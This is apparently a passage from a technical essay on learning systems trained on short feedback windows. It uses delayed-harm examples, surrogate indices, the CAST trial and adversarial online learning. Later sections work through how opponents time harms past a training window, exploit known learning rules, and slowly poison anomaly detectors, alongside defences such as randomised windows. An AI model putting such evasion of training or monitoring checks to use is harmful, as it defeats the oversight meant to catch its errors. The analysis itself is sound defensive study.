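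Traps are worse, because a learner can't recover from them even slowly. For such environments, Ryabko and Hutter guarantee only the long-run average reward still achievable after the worst possible start. If skipping a service could permanently cut a machine's output from 10 units a day to 3, the guarantee would be 3 units a day. Leike adds in his thesis that when recovery is impossible, even an agent that knows the environment perfectly may keep losing reward at a steady rate if it discounts the future and accepts an early gain that rules out a better outcome.

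### Extending the curve past the record

A defender can reply that a learner need not wait for day 400. It can measure how quickly the effects of an action fade over the first month and extend the curve. Suppose dependence is 0.1 at lag 10 and 0.02 at lag 30. An exponential and a power law can both pass through these two points:

| Lag in days | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
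| 20 | 0.036 | 0.045 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

At lag 400 the power law is nearly 200 billion times as large as the exponential. Whether this matters depends on the size of the possible loss. If the effect is a change in the chance of losing 300 units on day 400, the power law gives an expected loss of about 0.13 units, which is too small to justify a service. If the possible loss is 10,000 units, the expected loss is about 4.5 units under the power law and still practically zero under the exponential.

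The reply is partly right, because more data from the first month could show which of the two curves is right. Suppose the dependence is a change in the probability of an event that happens about 10% of the time. With a million records, half for each action, the standard error at each lag is about 0.0006. The curves differ by about 0.0085 at lag 20, which is about 14 standard errors.

Other curves are also possible. A small permanent effect could add 0.001 to the exponential at every lag. This would be easy to miss because it is less than two standard errors at any single lag, yet at day 400 it would be more than twice the power law's prediction. A hypothesis that follows the exponential exactly for 30 days and then jumps to 1 on day 400 has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 against the plain exponential. In world L, where dependence is zero from day 1 to day 399, extending the curve would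 lead the engineers to predict no damage.

Engineers can justify extending a curve beyond their data if they know what produces the effect. If it comes from a single latch with a constant chance of resetting each night, the effect decays exponentially at every lag, and 30 days of data are enough to estimate the rate. But they would have to examine the machine to learn that there is only one latch, because the same data are also compatible with a second latch that hardly ever resets.

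## Learning distant consequences from records and other agents

Most evidence about late effects comes from records left by people who have already seen them, such as manuals, repair logs, medical trials and histories. The proof that 30-day results leave the odds on world L unchanged doesn't apply to records that run past day 400. Suppose a system has a credence of 1 in 1,000 in world L and reads a manufacturer's manual that warns of failures about a year after a missed service. If that warning is 20 times as probable in world L as in world S, the credence rises to about 1 in 51, which is well above the break-even point of 1 in 300, so the system's decision changes.

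### Long delays in written text

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, so it can learn about a delayed effect without a training episode as long as the delay. For example, it can learn from a one-line report that a bearing failed thirteen months after a missed service. Later training on 30-day results would still reward the model for skipping service, but those results contain no evidence against what it learned from the report.

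Forecasting tests measure how well models turn text into predictions. Many use the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, such as whether UK economic growth would be faster in the second quarter than in the first. Agents built on eight recent models could search only for material published before that date. Searching improved every model's score, and the leading agents matched the prices on Polymarket, a betting site, for the 54 questions linked to it. The best model's squared error was still only about 31% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast, and on about a quarter of the questions the agents did worse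 on average than that forecast. The paper appeared in October, so its questions covered at most about three months.

By some measures, AI systems now forecast as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, though the comparison extrapolates from predictions the superforecasters made in 2024. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting competition. But the cup covers only four months, and nobody has yet rigorously tested AI forecasts over years, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

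ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, according to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026). But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that most of the questions resolved so far are those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in how they compare with AI forecasts. Asking models about past events would avoid waiting for questions to resolve, but a model may have learned the outcomes in training. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review based on eleven analyses by Metaculus, cites a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they did not know the outcomes.

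A few tests require longer-range predictions. In *LEAF* (2026), the model Gemini 3.1 Pro had to sort the future movement of medium-sized companies' shares into five classes. Given only past data series, it was right 33.8% of the time at three months and 40.2% at six. With added information about events, the figures were 35.9% and 49.1%, with margins of error of about 6 points.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids the wait for real outcomes by using Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilisations. Nine models read a report on the game at turn 60 and predicted what would happen later. Their average Brier score was 0.205 at 30 turns ahead and 0.264 at 210 turns, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. On numerical questions, such as how many cities a civilisation would have, the error grew 4.8-fold over the same range.

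Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, showed models the rising phase of simulated epidemics and asked for forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. Public health measures later brought the cases down. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between general capability and accuracy was −0.62. The more capable models tended to do worse, following the exponential growth further past its turning point. When growth was linear but could still end in a crash, the correlation was +0.61. In 1,339 records of measles seasons from before the vaccine, the correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead.

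Knowing about similar cases did not always help. When asked directly about episodes of hyperinflation, models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 questions. Yet one model, forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, then extrapolated the trend anyway, giving a median forecast about seven million times too high. A maintenance system could likewise contain the information that wear leads to sudden failure and still extrapolate the gradual trend of the first month.

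The system also needs to compare what will happen if it skips with what will happen if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year earlier, models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. In Freeciv, researchers can test these forecasts directly by copying a saved game, changing one thing and playing on. Lee and colleagues tried this by changing a civilisation's government in one pilot and adding 500 gold to its treasury in another, but they describe the results as demonstrations.

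### From a short experiment to a distant outcome

Economists have a more explicit way to use old records. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed the *surrogate index* for experiments whose final outcome would take too long to observe. It combines old records, which contain intermediate outcomes S, background facts X and the final outcome Y, with data from a new experiment, which records S, X and each subject's treatment A but ends before Y.

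The first step is to learn from the old records what the intermediate outcomes predict:

μ(S, X) = average Y among old cases with the same S and X

The second is to calculate μ for each subject in the experiment and compare the groups:

estimated long-term effect = average μ after treatment − average μ without it

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this estimate. *Unconfoundedness* means treatment in the experiment is as good as random among subjects with the same background. *Surrogacy* means that, given S and X, the treatment gives no further information about Y. *Comparability* means S and X predict Y in the same way in the old records and in the new experiment.

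Suppose the old records show that machines with a lot of metal in their oil on day 30 later suffered 270 units of damage on average, while the others suffered 20. The engineers run a new 30-day experiment. High metal appears in 60% of machines after a skipped service and 10% after a service. The predicted damage is then

after a skip: 0.6 × 270 + 0.4 × 20 = 170

after a service: 0.1 × 270 + 0.9 × 20 = 45

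The estimated effect of a skip is 125 units of late damage, and the engineers learned this in a month.

Athey and her co-authors applied the method to a job-training experiment in California. Using employment in the first year and a half as the surrogate, researchers could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from measuring the nine-year outcome directly. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) explains that when surrogacy holds, an index can give a more precise estimate than the real outcome because it discards irrelevant variation.

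In world L, however, the system's observations in the first 30 days are the same after a skip as after a service, so an index built from them would estimate an effect of zero. The engineers need to measure some physical trace of the skip, and they need old records that show what that trace leads to.

### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system and leaves the patient with extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a fatal loss of rhythm. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. They expected the drugs to save lives because patients with more extra beats were more likely to die.

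The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would reduce deaths. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* says the trial randomly assigned 1,498 patients to flecainide, encainide or a placebo. All had survived a heart attack in the previous two years and had at least six extra beats an hour. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, the trial's 1991 report counted 63 deaths among the 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among the 743 on placebo. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* adds that a continuation of the trial with a third drug ended in 1992, again with more deaths in the treated group.

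A surrogate index based on extra beats alone would have predicted fewer deaths. The surrogacy assumption failed because the drugs also affected the heart in ways that the number of extra beats did not capture. Adding more intermediate measures makes the assumption more plausible, but helps only if one of them captures the pathway that causes harm.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes another way the index can be wrong, even if the treatment works entirely through the measured outcomes. Suppose badly scarred hearts cause both extra beats and deaths. The beats will then predict deaths in old records even if suppressing them saves nobody, so the index will exaggerate the drug's benefit. Statisticians use the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where a treatment improves the intermediate outcome but worsens the final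 one.

The trial's result may have led to an overcorrection. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that treatment guidelines extended the warning to related drugs and to patients with other heart diseases without relevant data. A result for one drug or group of patients need not hold for another.

### How well short experiments predict

Companies that run many online experiments can check an index against results they later observe. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 tests at Netflix and compared decisions based on two weeks of data with decisions based on two months. Of the changes Netflix would have approved using the index, 79% were also winners at two months. These approvals would have included 65% of all two-month winners. The paper estimates that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week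 experiments to get the same gains as from two-month ones. A faster method can be worth those mistakes when a company can run many cheap, reversible tests, but a maintenance system with one machine can't run that many.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* tested a longer delay of 18 months. After the first month, estimates from its index were indistinguishable from those based on the actual revenue from customers over the full period. Choosing whom to target by raw short-term revenue, however, did not detectably improve on existing practice. The early results were useful mainly because they could be interpreted using older records.

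Many people in industry use a cruder method, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls the "autosurrogate". It treats an early change in a metric as a forecast of the eventual change, sometimes after multiplying it by a fixed factor. This would be disastrous for the machine, because a skip saves 1 unit in the first month, and multiplying that by any positive factor predicts a long-run saving. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) instead uses many past experiments, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* proposes a way to correct for unobserved common causes. Such methods can only be checked if somebody has waited for the real outcome at least once.

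### Logs of what other agents did

A learner can also study logs of another agent's actions. Suppose a human crew services each machine with a probability of one half every day, and the engineers want to know what would happen under a different policy. The standard correction, *importance weighting*, gives extra weight to logs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. With b for the crew's policy and π for the new one, the weight of a log of T days is

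w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | history) / b(aₜ | history)

The average of w times the total reward is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected total reward. The engineers don't need a model of the machine, because its probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator of w and cancel out.

As the logs get longer, a few weights become enormous and the rest shrink towards zero. The average of w² measures how bad this is, since N logs are then worth roughly N/(average of w²) direct runs of the new policy. If the new policy skips with probability q each day, that average is

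[ (q² + (1 − q)²) / ½ ]ᵀ

| New policy's daily chance of skipping | Logs per equivalent run, 30 days | Logs per equivalent run, 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.3 | 54 |
| 70% | 86 | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 100% | about 1 billion | 3 × 10¹²⁰ |

A policy that always skips can be assessed only from logs in which the crew skipped every day. A policy that differs only slightly from the crew's behaviour is far easier to assess, even over 400 days.

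The effect of one skip, followed by the crew's usual choices, is even easier to estimate. Only one choice needs a weight, so the engineers can compare machines that missed a service on a given day with machines that did not. In world L this comparison would reveal the harm, because each skip does its own damage. It would not reveal the benefit of the lubricant that works only after 30 consecutive treatments, which the crew may never have tried.

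These calculations assume that the crew chose at random. Suppose the crew listens to each machine, and half the machines are noisy. The crew services 90% of the noisy machines and 10% of the quiet ones. After a service, noisy machines suffer 500 units of later damage and quiet ones 20, while skipping adds 100 in either case. The average in the log is then

after a service: 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 20 = 452

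after a skip: 0.1 × 600 + 0.9 × 120 = 168

Servicing appears to cause 284 units of damage, although it prevents 100. If the log recorded the noise, the engineers could compare serviced and unserviced machines that were equally noisy. Without that record, more logs of the same kind would only make them more confident in the wrong answer.

### Cassava, and rats that avoid a flavour

People act on many beliefs about slow effects without seeing the evidence. Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which argues that human success depends heavily on inherited culture, gives the well-known example of cassava (manioc), a root crop. Some varieties contain toxic amounts of cyanide. People in the Amazon scrape, grate, soak and boil the roots, then leave them for two days, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Few of them have ever seen cyanide poisoning, because nobody departs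 from the method. *How should people approach traditions?*, a University of Notre Dame essay on the relevant chapter, introduces the chapter's idea of *causal opacity*, which means that people may follow a practice without understanding why it works.

Henrich emphasises that boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but the remaining cyanide can do harm that appears only after years. A cook who skipped the other steps would save hours of work and see no ill effects for a long time. Training that counted only the first 30 days of consequences would reward the same shortcut.

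Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, find it much less intuitive that people should be disposed to copy such opaque practices blindly. Taste is one alternative explanation, since a cook who wants to remove the bitterness can tell at the next meal whether a step worked. But if Henrich is right about boiling, taste cannot explain the steps that only prevent slow poisoning.

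A custom's long survival is not good evidence for it by itself. Fudenberg and Levine's superstition about the river also lasted, because nobody tried the alternative. The evidence for cassava processing is better because people who use the Amazonian methods can be compared with people who don't. Henrich writes that the Portuguese took the plant to West Africa without those methods, and that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in Africa centuries later.

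Some animals inherit expectations about how long an effect can take to appear, genetically rather than through culture. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink sweetened water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that received electric shocks later avoided water accompanied by the light and noise, while rats that became ill avoided the sweet taste. Garcia and his colleagues also found that rats learned to avoid a flavour when illness followed about an hour after drinking, and later experiments extended the gap to several hours. In most other animal learning experiments of the time, a delay of more than a few seconds or minutes made learning difficult.

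The rat therefore has different priors for different kinds of cause. It behaves as if food can cause illness hours later, while lights and sounds go with immediate pain. Rats didn't have to learn this from their own meals, because evolution favoured animals that avoided poisonous food. The built-in link can mislead, as when cancer patients come to dislike a food they ate before chemotherapy. The rat's example suggests that assuming different delays for different kinds of effect is better than using one curve for all of them. Engineers could design a system to expect wear and corrosion to act over years and a wiring fault to act within seconds.

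### Effects said to last for centuries

Economists who study *historical persistence* find that present-day wealth, trust or health in a place reflects what happened there centuries ago. If they are right, events in human societies often have strong effects centuries later, which would count against a short-range prior for any system that acts on institutions.

The economist Morgan Kelly doubts much of this evidence because neighbouring places resemble each other, so a hundred districts may provide far fewer than a hundred independent observations. Suppose a study covers 400 districts in 20 regions, and the districts within each region are practically identical, so that there are really only 20 observations. An analysis that counts 400 will make its standard errors too small by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. An effect that seems to be 4.5 standard errors from zero is then really only one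 standard error from zero.

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly generated artificial maps of spatially correlated noise and used one to predict another. Even modest correlation between neighbours made the reported significance levels wrong by several orders of magnitude. His *Understanding Persistence* then applied three basic checks to 25 studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. Conley and Kelly (2024) have since proposed a regression method for spatially correlated data.

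This removes some of the evidence for very long effects, but it doesn't show that effects are short, because a study with 20 independent observations can easily miss a real effect. The same mistake can occur with machines, since a thousand repair logs from one factory may not be independent if they share a climate, a supplier and a foreman.

### Failures that left no record

Records can be missing evidence of harm. Suppose 1,000 machines missed a service and 200 of them later suffered severe damage, but the factory scrapped 180 of those and deleted their files. Only 20 of the remaining 820 machines, or 2.4%, would be recorded as damaged, when the true share was 20%. A learner trained on these files would underestimate the risk about eightfold. Text can have the opposite bias, because newspapers report a machine that explodes but not the thousands that run normally.

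A deeper problem is that old logs may not show the effects of actions without precedent. The logs describe crews who each looked after a few machines and skipped maintenance at different times. If one AI system maintains 10,000 machines and skips maintenance on all of them in the same week, the bearings may all fail together, and there would not be enough spare parts. The damage per skip could then be far more than 300 units, which no number of old logs would show. This would violate the surrogate index's comparability assumption.

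Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. One possible reason is that their usual method, which starts from how often something has happened before, works badly in this field. Some experts instead think the errors are related and may not continue. Either way, a designer has less reason to trust historical frequencies when predicting how AI systems will behave than when predicting how bearings will.

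### What the designers know and the learner cannot test

The designers' evidence can justify a prior that the learner cannot test. If the manufacturer followed 1,000 machines for two years after a missed service and found no late damage, Laplace's rule supports a credence of about 1 in 1,000 in world L. This only partly answers the objection, because the evidence supports a prior only for the kind of effect it covers. It may justify a short-range prior for wiring and a long-range one for wear.

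The designers then have to do the testing that the learner cannot. If the supplier changes the bearing metal in the third year, the 30-day results may look the same, and the system will keep using a figure that is now wrong. The designers may also have a reason to prefer one answer. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, the philosopher Bennett Holman thinks the heart drugs show how industry money can distort medical evidence. He rejects the usual lesson, that statistical evidence is better than reasoning about mechanisms. A company that sells automated maintenance might similarly find it convenient to believe that skipped services do no harm.

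Doubt about whether the old records still apply can outweigh the records themselves. Suppose the engineers think there is a 5% chance that a new model of machine differs from the old ones in a way that makes 1 in 10 of them type L. Their credence in world L should be

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006, or about 1 in 170

This is above the break-even point of 1 in 300, so the system should service the machine. Even a million old machines without late damage would lower the credence only to about 1 in 200. To justify skipping the service, the engineers need evidence about the new model, such as an inspection that could find traces of a skipped service, or machines of that model that have run for more than 400 days.

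## Opponents who exploit the assumption

Engineers can use old records to predict wear because bearings wear out in the same way however the system is trained. A supplier, a rival or an attacker, however, may act differently once they know how the training works. Suppose the harmful effects of some action become half as common with every 30 days of delay. A 30-day feedback window then misses half of them, and a 300-day window misses about 1 in 1,000. But an opponent who knows the window and wants to keep the harm out of the training score will wait until day 31 or day 301 respectively, so either window will miss all of this harm.

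No one could have predicted either date from records of past delays, because the opponent worked out each one from the system's design. The regularity of ordinary environments doesn't help much, since a forecaster that is right on average can still be wrong at the moments an opponent chooses.

### Regret and policy regret

Researchers study this problem as a repeated game. On each of T rounds, the learner chooses an action Xₜ and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012), the loss fₜ may depend on everything the learner has done so far. An opponent is *oblivious* if the loss depends only on the current action, and *adaptive* if it can also depend on earlier ones.

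The usual measure of success is *regret*, which compares the learner with the best single action y:

regret = max over y of E Σ [ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y) ]

The comparison changes the action on round t but keeps the learner's real history before it. *Policy regret* changes the history too:

policy regret = E Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

The two are equal for an oblivious opponent, but they can differ enormously when early actions have late effects. Take a system that skips every service for 1,000 days in world L. Damage arrives on the last 600 days and comes to 180,000 units. Ordinary regret asks what the system would have lost on each day by servicing on that day alone. The answer is always 1 unit more, because the day's damage comes from a skip 400 days earlier. The system's ordinary regret is therefore zero. Servicing every day would have cost 1,000 units in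 total, so its policy regret is 179,000. (Dividing every loss by 301 would bring the numbers into the required range.)

Arora and his co-authors point out that ordinary regret describes an impossible situation, in which the learner plays different actions but the opponent still reacts to the original ones. A learner can achieve low regret by provoking the opponent into making every action equally bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) agrees that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent. The low-regret guarantee of many standard learning algorithms therefore does not protect against delayed harm.

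### An opponent who never forgives

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. One simple opponent is enough to prove this. Let y be an action that the learner chooses on the first round with positive probability p. The opponent assigns no loss on the first round. On every later round, it assigns a loss of 1 to all actions if the learner started with y, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is about pT, while always playing another action would have given a loss of 0.

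On the first round, the learner must choose at least one of its two actions with probability ½ or more, so the opponent can make it lose about half a unit per round on average. The learner's later actions don't change its losses, so its ordinary regret is zero.

A common reply is that most opponents have limited memory. Arora and colleagues call an opponent *m-memory-bounded* if the loss depends only on the current action and the previous m actions. A customer who forgets bad service after a month is an example. Such an opponent can't punish an early mistake forever, so the environment is recoverable in much the same way as Ryabko and Hutter's value-stable environments.

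The learner can exploit the forgetting by changing its mind less often. It takes an ordinary algorithm and plays each action the algorithm picks for τ rounds in a row, then reports the average loss to the algorithm as if it were the loss from one round. The first m rounds of each batch are unreliable, because the opponent is still reacting to earlier actions. If the original algorithm has regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, and τ is larger than m, then

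policy regret ≤ τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer batches reduce the middle term, which comes from the unreliable rounds, but give the algorithm fewer results to learn from. For EXP3, a standard algorithm that learns only from the losses of the actions it takes, the batch length that best balances these effects makes policy regret grow as T^(2/3), so average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The bound shrinks slowly, however. With two actions and a batch length chosen to suit m, it falls to 0.1 per round after about 65,500 × m rounds. That is about 2 million rounds for a memory of 30 rounds, and 26 million for a memory of 400. At one decision a day, 26 million rounds would take about 72,000 years.

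Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that no algorithm can improve on the T^(2/3) rate by more than logarithmic factors if the learner sees only its own losses, even when the opponent remembers just one previous action. In their construction, the losses of all the actions wander up and down together, and one action is always slightly better than the others. The learner can identify it only by switching back and forth, and each switch adds 1 to its loss. Seeing the losses of every action would solve this problem, but *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) shows that even then the T^(2/3) limit remains for bounded-memory opponents in general.

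### Playing against a known learning rule

An opponent can also profit without reacting to anything the learner does. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies *mean-based* learners, which nearly always play the action with the highest total payoff so far. Many standard algorithms, including EXP3, have mean-based versions.

The paper's example is a game where the opponent chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff, then the learner's. The 0.01 stands for a small positive number.

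| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose first that the opponent must announce a fixed mixture of rows, and the learner then chooses its best reply. If the mixture puts more than half its weight on Bottom, the learner plays Mid and the opponent loses 2 a round. With any other mixture, the opponent gets at most 0 whichever column the learner plays. The most the opponent can get by announcing a mixture, called the *Stackelberg value*, is therefore 0.

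Suppose the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first half, the learner's totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Mid and 0 for Right, and it has been playing Left. Once the opponent changes to Bottom, Left loses its lead within about five rounds. Mid now earns 1 a round, but its total starts at −500 and doesn't catch up with Right's until the end. The learner therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds, and the opponent gains about 990 units.

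The learner finishes with a total of about 0, and no single column would have given it more, so its regret is nearly zero. But it could have earned about 500 units by playing Mid throughout the second half.

This example is a problem for both sides of the debate over the short-range prior. The opponent fixed the whole plan in advance, so none of the learner's actions affect later rounds, and the prior is correct. The learner still loses, because the opponent chose the plan to exploit the learner's rule. A longer memory would not have helped, since the learner already remembers everything. If it had judged the columns by only the last 30 rounds, it would have switched to Mid after about 16 rounds of Bottom, and the opponent would have lost about 940 units on the plan.

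Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, found the same weakness in auctions. In their example, an item is worth ¼ to the buyer in half the rounds, ½ in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of ¼ per round, or 300 units over 1,200 rounds. If the seller instead gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges 1, a mean-based buyer keeps buying as long as its total gain from buying is positive. When its value is ¼, it stops at round 800, but when its value is ½, it keeps overpaying until the end. The seller earns 400 units, and a more elaborate version of the scheme earns nearly all of the 600 units that the items are worth to the buyer.

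The buyer's behaviour looks foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan. Braverman and colleagues note that a buyer can't easily tell whether a run of high prices is the new norm or an anomaly. They also cite evidence that most advertisers on Bing bid in a way consistent with no-regret learning.

### Limits on the exploiter

A stronger learning rule can prevent this exploitation. *Swap regret* measures how much a learner would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. In the row-and-column game, replacing Right with Mid would have gained the learner about 495 units, so its swap regret is large even though its ordinary regret is not. Deng and colleagues prove that if swap regret per round shrinks to zero, an opponent can't average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner that has only two actions, or whose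 losses are exactly the opponent's gains. For auctions, Braverman and colleagues give a learning rule under which the seller can earn no more in the long run than by charging the best fixed price.

Random errors in the learner's information are less useful to an opponent. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) study games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as a penalty kick against a goalkeeper who learns from imperfect scouting reports. They prove that an opponent who knows the learning rule and can predict the learner's average response to the noise can often gain an amount that grows as √T over T rounds. This is small compared with the gains in other games. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 units, while a scheme like the one in the table could earn about a million.

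Finding the best plan may also be impractical. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) show that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can come close to the best plan against one standard learner in every game. (P = NP is the widely doubted claim that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.) But an opponent needs only a profitable plan, and playing Top and then Bottom takes no computation. Assos and colleagues also cite an efficient method for planning against learners with small memories, so a short memory may make the opponent's task easier. All these theorems concern simple learning rules with known formulas and do not establish how exploitable language-model agents are.

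### Building trust and cashing in

An opponent who waits for a feedback window to close usually has to behave well in the meantime. Suppose a supplier gives the maintenance system 1 unit of extra value per round for w rounds, then takes G units through a contract the system can't leave. If training scores the decision to rely on the supplier by its results over those w rounds, the decision looks good.

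The supplier multiplies later amounts by δ per round. In today's terms, the good behaviour costs

1 + δ + … + δ^(w−1) = (1 − δ^w)/(1 − δ)

and the final gain is worth δ^w G. The scheme pays only if

G > (δ^(−w) − 1)/(1 − δ)

| Supplier's discount per round | G needed for w = 30 | G needed for w = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 226 | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.99 | 35 | 1,940 |
| 0.999 | 30.5 | 350 |
| 1 | 30 | 300 |

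At a discount of 0.99, a window ten times as long raises the threshold 55-fold, which supports the reply that patience is expensive. But if a round is a day, an opponent with this discount is extremely impatient and values a payment due in a year at under 3% of the same payment today. A firm that borrows at 10% a year has a daily discount of about 0.9997, so its threshold for a 300-day window is only about 312. A discount of 0.99 is more realistic if it includes the risk that the scheme ends early, for example through an audit with a 1% chance of exposing the supplier each day.

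The calculation assumes that the supplier knows w, is certain to collect G, faces no later punishment and gains nothing from behaving well. If honest trade earns the supplier 1 unit a round, it loses nothing by waiting. Collecting G ends the trade, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 units at a discount factor of 0.99. The supplier will therefore collect G if it exceeds 100, however long the window is.

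Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyses both sides of this choice. In his models, someone has to decide whether to trust a partner whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only by acting reliably. The partner therefore benefits from building a reputation and, in some situations, from later exploiting it. The theory also explains why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. But the person in Sobel's models knows that the partner may be an enemy, while a learner that considers only the results inside its window ignores that possibility. If an honest and a dishonest supplier behave identically for w rounds, a good record over those rounds is no evidence of which one the learner is dealing with.

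Designers can respond by limiting G instead of lengthening w. The threshold is at least w, however patient the supplier is, so suppliers can't profit from the scheme if the system lets them take at most 1 unit for each past round in which they gave up 1 unit.

### Gradual poisoning of training data

A system that keeps retraining on recent data gives opponents another way to exploit a delay. Anomaly detectors in computer networks learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. An attacker who can influence the traffic can slowly change what the detector treats as normal, then launch the real attack later. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested this "boiling frog" strategy on data from a research network in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008). The detector missed 4% of attacks when it had trained on clean data, and about half after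 three weeks of gradual poisoning.

According to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, an attacker who goes slowly needs much less false traffic but has to wait moderately longer. Like the patient supplier, the attacker accepts a delay so that nothing in any one week looks wrong. If a rule compares each week only with the one before and allows a rise of up to 2%, a quantity can grow 2.8-fold in a year without triggering it. Comparing the data with a trusted older baseline as well would reveal the drift.

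The weakness depends on the detector. The same research group also developed a defence, described in *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009). *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) argues that a neural-network detector for industrial control systems is robust.

### Secret and randomised windows

If an opponent needs to know the window's length to exploit it, the engineers could keep the length secret. This works poorly for a fixed window, because a supplier who deals with many copies of the system can try different delays on different copies to find the length.

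Choosing a new random window for each decision is better. Suppose that after every round, scoring continues with probability β. A result t rounds later then counts with probability βᵗ. If the supplier's payments go to the system and G comes out of the system's own reward, the average score for relying on the supplier is

(1 − β^w)/(1 − β) − β^w G

This is the supplier's profit with the sign reversed and β in place of δ. If β is at least as large as δ, reliance has a negative average score under any scheme that is profitable for the supplier, so training discourages it.

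A more patient supplier can still succeed. With β at 0.99 and δ at 0.999, a 300-round scheme is profitable for the supplier if G is above 350, but the system's average score for relying on the supplier stays positive until G reaches 1,940. The engineers could raise β to 0.999, but the average window would grow from about 100 rounds to about 1,000, and someone would have to record results for that long. Randomising the window removes the fixed cutoff that the opponent was exploiting, but the engineers still need some long records.

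Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite related work on contracts by Guruganesh and colleagues, which shows that uncertainty about how long a relationship will last can reduce the advantage of someone who exploits a learning partner.

### Where opponents are rare enough to ignore

Whether to guard against opponents depends on how common they are and how much they could take. If vetting a supplier costs 1 unit and a dishonest one would take 300, vetting breaks even when 1 in 300 suppliers is dishonest, the same ratio as for servicing. A system that controls a bearing's temperature from sensors inside a locked factory can usually ignore opponents, because the bearing has no interests of its own and few outsiders can reach the sensors. Opponents are a greater concern in auctions, purchasing, fraud detection and network security, where other people can gain from the system's mistakes, and in tasks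 where an agent reads web pages or email that anyone could have written.

Opponents can also become more or less common after deployment. Suppose 10,000 copies of the maintenance system share one record of each supplier's reliability. A supplier could build a good record by serving a single copy well for 300 rounds, then exploit all 10,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, this would be profitable if the supplier could take more than about 0.2 units from each copy.

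## Using a false short-range assumption as a safety measure

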